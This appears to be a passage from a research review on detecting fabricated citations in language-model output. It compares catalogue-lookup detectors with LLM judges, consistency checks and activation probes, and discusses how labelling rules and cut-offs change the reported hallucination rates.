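Most users of commercial models also can't use probes, because the companies don't release the activations. They have to choose among methods that work from text, and perhaps from token probabilities. An LLM judge that sees the source is the natural first candidate for checking faithfulness. A few hundred labelled outputs from the model being monitored would be a better guide to the judge's performance than a high rank on answers from Llama.

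## Testing detectors of fabricated citations

An LLM judge can check a summary against its source, but it can't determine by reading alone whether the works in a reference list exist. Searching a few catalogues is often enough to find out. Sampling methods may fail to detect a fabricated reference, because a generator can repeat it across samples.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) found that a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited a nonexistent computer vision paper called "Neuralrgb-d". The same false reference had appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, so the generator may have learned it there. If so, it could produce the reference every time. A careless search could also wrongly confirm the reference, because the title appears online in the preprint's reference list, so the search has to find a record of the work itself.

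### Four kinds of bad citation

Citations go wrong in four ways, and each takes different evidence to detect:

- No such work exists. A thorough search of catalogues and the web finds no record of it.
- The work exists, but the citation gives the wrong authors, year, venue or other details. A field-by-field comparison with the record shows the error.
- The web address is dead or invented. Opening it shows that it fails, but only an archive can show whether a page was ever there.
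- The work exists and the details are right, but it doesn't support the claim. Someone has to read it, so this is a faithfulness check, and a catalogue is no help.

Ansari classified 100 bad citations from 53 NeurIPS 2025 papers by their main fault. The company GPTZero had found them by scanning 4,841 accepted papers with a tool that flagged references it couldn't verify, which its staff then checked. Of the 100, 66 were total fabrications and 27 mixed real and false details. Four had a working identifier that belonged to another paper, two contained placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and one had a plausible but nonexistent title.

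These shares are rough because one person did all the coding and the categories overlap. "Mixed" covers both real papers with wrong authors and real authors credited with papers they never wrote, so some of the 27 works in that category don't exist either. Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined several faults, but that follows from the procedure, which assigned every citation a secondary code. GPTZero's search couldn't find citations that misrepresented real works, so the number of such citations is unknown.

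Four studies from 2026 label bad citations in different ways. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) labels a reference fake if no record of it exists or if any core field is wrong. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) presents the detector CiteTracer and a scheme of 12 codes in three classes. Three codes are for real references, including ones with harmless formatting differences. Six are for hallucinated references, one for each type of wrong field. The other three are for "potential" cases that a person should check, such as nicknames, blog posts, and page numbers that no catalogue lists.

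In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three models with web search write reference entries for 931 real papers and labelled nine fields in each entry. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked only web addresses.

| Case | CiteAudit | CiteTracer | BibTeX entries | Web addresses |
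|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such work | Fake | Hallucinated | Does not arise, since every request names a real paper | Not checked |
| Real work, wrong details | Fake if a core field is wrong | Hallucinated if a record contradicts the field; potential if no record covers it | Fabricated, substituted, partly correct or missing, for each field | Not checked |
| Bad address or identifier | Fake | Hallucinated | An error in the DOI field | Stale if an archive has the page; hallucinated if not |
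| Real work, unsupported claim | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### One set of references, several hallucination rates

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, had ten models without search produce 69,557 citations and compared each with three catalogues. The best match gets a score out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of different words in both. Naser's main analysis calls everything below 80 hallucinated, but the published breakdown allows other cut-offs:

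| A citation counts as hallucinated if it scores | Share of citations |
|---|---|
| below 80 | 41.7% |
| below 65 | 17.4% |
| below 50 | 4.5% |
| below 30 (no resemblance to any indexed work) | 2.5% |

The strictest cut-off mostly flags works that exist. A model with web search checked 75 citations that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. A reference that omits a four-word subtitle from a ten-word title scores 36 for the title and 76 in total, even if everything else is right, so it counts as hallucinated. But a reference with the right title and year and entirely invented authors scores 80 and passes.

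The cut-off also changes which generators look reliable. At a cut-off of 80, hallucination rates range from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At 65, they range from 9.3% to 23.8%. Moving from 80 to 65 drops GPT-5-nano from second to fifth and Kimi K2.5 from sixth to last, and the rank correlation (rho) between the two rankings is 0.76. All ten models are older than the current frontier, so these rates are a poor guide to today's models.

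The range is even wider for the BibTeX entries. At least one field was wrong or missing in 49.1% of the 2,793 entries, but only 14 entries (0.5%) had three or more fields taken from the wrong source, which the study used as a sign that the model had described a different paper. GPT-5 ranked second of three models by share of correct fields (81.4%) and last by share of fully correct entries (46.1%).

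Two definitions of a fabricated web address are in use. The first counts any address that doesn't load, and the second counts only those that also have no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large web archive. In Rao and colleagues' comparison of ten systems, 10.1% of the addresses from OpenAI's deep research agent didn't load, but only 3.5% also had no archived copy. For GPT-4.1, both figures were 5.4%. The agent therefore gave a larger share of dead links than GPT-4.1 but a smaller share of apparently invented ones. Across the ten systems, the rank correlation (rho) between the two definitions' rankings is only about 0.33.

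Gaps in the archive can inflate the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues describe as lower bounds, because a real page that went offline before anyone archived it counts as invented. Rao and colleagues also had to decide how to treat sites that block automated checks. Reddit pages make up 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations, and the share of its addresses that don't load is 8.5% if those pages count as live and 26.7% if they count as dead.

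### How a lookup detector works

A lookup detector has to check a citation's details as well as whether the work exists, as one of Ansari's examples shows. A NeurIPS paper cited *MuSR* as an EMNLP 2023 paper by Zayne Sprague, Xi Ye, Kyle Richardson and Greg Durrett. The work is real, but it appeared at ICLR 2024, Richardson is not an author, and the citation omits two actual authors.

1. *Extract.* The detector finds the reference in the paper and splits it into title, authors, venue, year and identifiers. An error here looks like an error in the citation. In CiteTracer, a rule-based parser got the authors right in 85.6% of references, and having a language model reread the text raised this to 98.2%.
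2. *Search.* CiteTracer starts with a cache of known works, then opens any links in the reference, queries eight catalogues, and finally searches the web. A detector shouldn't rely on the identifier alone, because a wrong one leads to another paper's record and makes every field look false. For *MuSR*, a title search should find the right record.
3. *Match the fields.* The detector removes harmless differences, such as capital letters and venue abbreviations, and compares what is left. The title of *MuSR* matches, while the authors, venue and year do not.
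4. *Decide.* CiteTracer counts any added or missing surname as a hallucination unless the citation says "et al.", so it should flag this reference. CiteAudit's final rule requires only a matching title and broadly matching authors, so its detector could accept it.
5. *Abstain.* If the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts a field, the detector can pass the reference to a person. CiteTracer does this when the main details match but no source lists, for example, the volume number. CiteAudit has only two verdicts and calls a reference fake if its last search fails.

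CiteTracer settled 3.6% of its test references from the cache or by recognizing a non-academic source, and another 61.7% with fixed matching rules. It sent the remaining 34.7% to language models, so this kind of "lookup tool" is partly an LLM judge that is required to search.

### Where false alarms come from

Catalogues have gaps, so a detector that treated one failed lookup as proof of fabrication would flag real papers. Every paper in the BibTeX study exists, but 11.1% of lookups found no record, and the share was 18.2% in AI. Trying other queries helps a great deal, since only 2.1% of entries had no successful lookup.

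Preprints make citations harder to check because one work can have two correct citations. Of the quantum computing papers that Rao and Callison-Burch first sampled, 44.8% had both a journal version and an arXiv preprint, and they counted either as correct. But for AI, their source listed an arXiv version for only five of 247 papers, which is surely far too few. So when a model cited the preprint of a paper from ICML, an AI conference, they marked the venue as wrong. CiteAudit's detector allows for a change of venue and a gap of up to two years between preprint and publication.

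Adding, removing or replacing one content word in a title makes the match fail, so the detector catches subtly altered titles. But authors sometimes retitle a paper between preprint and publication, and if the search returns only the new title, a correct citation of the preprint looks fabricated.

Author names are also difficult to check. In the BibTeX study, author accuracy was 90.7% when only the first author's surname had to match and 79.6% when all surnames did. About a quarter of the entries that failed only the stricter test did so because of formatting, such as accents and multi-word surnames.

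Reading references from a PDF adds errors. CiteTracer wrongly labeled 3.3% of sound references as hallucinated when it received structured entries and 6.8% when it read them from a PDF. If each of the 4,841 scanned NeurIPS papers had 50 references, a rate of 6.8% would produce about 16,500 false alarms, compared with the 100 fabrications that GPTZero found. The real figure might be lower, since two thirds of the test's sound references have deliberately altered formatting, but a person would still have to check every flag.

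### Lookup tools against LLM judges

Two of the studies test both kinds of detector. Shi and colleagues used one set of 6,086 references with constructed errors and another of 3,356 references from real manuscripts with natural errors. Fake references make up 41% of the constructed set and 14% of the natural one, so instead of F1, the table gives the share of fake references caught and the share of real ones wrongly flagged. It ranks the detectors by balanced accuracy.

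| Detector | Constructed: caught, false alarms | Rank | Natural: caught, false alarms | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's lookup tool | 97.1%, 3.8% | 1 | 95.1%, 5.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4%, 0% | 2 | 78.4%, 47.7% | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2%, 14.2% | 3 | 75.2%, 14.3% | 2 |
| GPTZero | 72.4%, 17.4% | 4 | 72.4%, 47.0% | 5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.0%, 26.2% | 5 | 20.3%, 26.2% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.5%, 10.6% | 6 | 17.8%, 10.6% | 7 |
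| Qwen3-Next 80B | 50.6%, 38.2% | 7 | 50.1%, 38.2% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0%, 93.8% | 8 | 74.7%, 26.2% | 3 |

CiteAudit's own tool leads on both sets, but the order below it changes a lot, and rho between the two rankings is 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes from last place to third. GPT-5.2 flagged as fabricated none of the 3,586 real references in one set and nearly half of the 2,889 in the other, possibly because references in manuscripts are messier than catalogue entries.

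The natural-error results need checking before anyone relies on them, because some match the constructed-error results more closely than two independent samples normally should. For Gemini, Mixtral, Llama and Qwen, the number of false alarms on the natural set is within one reference of the number expected from their false-alarm rates on the constructed set. Sampling error alone should produce gaps of 20 or more. GPTZero's share of fakes caught matches just as closely across the two sets, and Shi and colleagues present that match as evidence that their constructed errors resemble natural ones.

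It is also unclear how the tool could miss only 72 of the 2,500 fakes. Its printed judging prompt omits the identifier and accepts shortened author lists, yet the constructed errors include false identifiers and deleted authors.

Li, Lin and Ma compared CiteTracer with three chatbots and two existing tools on 2,450 references, most of which they had altered in a controlled way. When given structured entries, CiteTracer caught 99.8% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the sound ones, while GPT-5.5 caught 96.7% and wrongly flagged 5.9%. Hallucinator, a tool that searches more than ten databases, caught only 24.5% of the hallucinated references. It bases its verdict on title and author, and a perfect check of those fields would have caught only 34%, because the rest had errors elsewhere.

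The rule for counting the "potential" class matters as much as the choice of detector. The table gives F1 scores for CiteTracer and GPT-5.5, computed from their published verdicts.

| Treatment of the "potential" class | CiteTracer | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| These references are sound; only a "hallucinated" verdict is a flag | 0.985 | 0.892 |
| These references are hallucinated; only a "hallucinated" verdict is a flag | 0.883 | 0.930 |
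| These references are hallucinated; a "potential" verdict is also a flag | 0.979 | 0.958 |

The middle row is a reasonable choice for a strict reader who has no staff to review doubtful cases. Of the 271 references classed as "potential", 180 contain a volume, page range, publisher or location that a language model made up. They are in this class only because the made-up detail could not be disproved using any catalogue.

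CiteTracer's advantage on this class comes largely from its instructions. When Li, Lin and Ma kept the search the same but replaced its three specialized judges with one general judge, its F1 on the class fell from 0.958 to 0.208, below GPT-5.5's 0.438. On a second test with 1,000 biomedical references, built by the same method, GPT-5.5 scored 0.928 and CiteTracer 0.942, so the large gap may be specific to the first test.

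CiteTracer was also tested on 957 fabricated citations that conference chairs had identified in rejected submissions. It labeled 929 (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential". But this set contains no valid references, so a program that flagged everything would score 100%.

Detectors that look up references don't always beat chatbots. GPTZero searches databases and the web, but it ranks below Gemini 3 Pro on both of CiteAudit's sets. In the CiteTracer test, it flagged 37% of valid references. The two lookup systems that beat every chatbot did so on benchmarks built by their own makers, and neither study compares the two systems with each other.

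### General-purpose detectors on citations

Researchers have applied several ideas from general-purpose detectors to citations. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested consistency by asking a model several times who wrote a title it had produced, then measuring how much the author lists overlapped. The lists often differed for invented titles, while the model often recalled who wrote the real ones. They labeled a reference real if an exact-match web search found its title, and these labels agreed with each of four experts on at least 99 of 100 references. Because the search checks only the title, it misses errors in other details, and it could accept a false reference that other papers have copied, such as "Neuralrgb-d".

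Naser found that when a model repeated a citation in at least two of three runs, the citation matched a real work 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for citations that appeared once. Repetition is good evidence that a work exists, but discarding every citation that appears only once would also discard many real works. A classifier that used only features of the reference's text, such as the length of the author list, reached an AUROC of 0.876. On models left out of its training, its AUROC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 to 0.916.

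In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the internal activations of Qwen2.5-32B, each to detect errors in one citation field, such as the title or authors. The probes' AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on and between 0.46 and 0.59 on the others. A probe that detects false titles may thus be useless for detecting false authors. Part of the drop may simply occur because titles and lists of names probably produce different activations whether or not they are correct.

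None of these studies compares its method with a lookup tool, which would have an advantage because most of their labels came from a catalogue or web search. The studies also do not report how the same detectors rank on ordinary factual errors or unfaithful summaries, so the rank correlation between those tests and a citation test has not been measured. Measuring it would require running SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy, a probe, an LLM judge and a lookup tool on one set of references, with people labelling each of the four kinds of bad citation separately.
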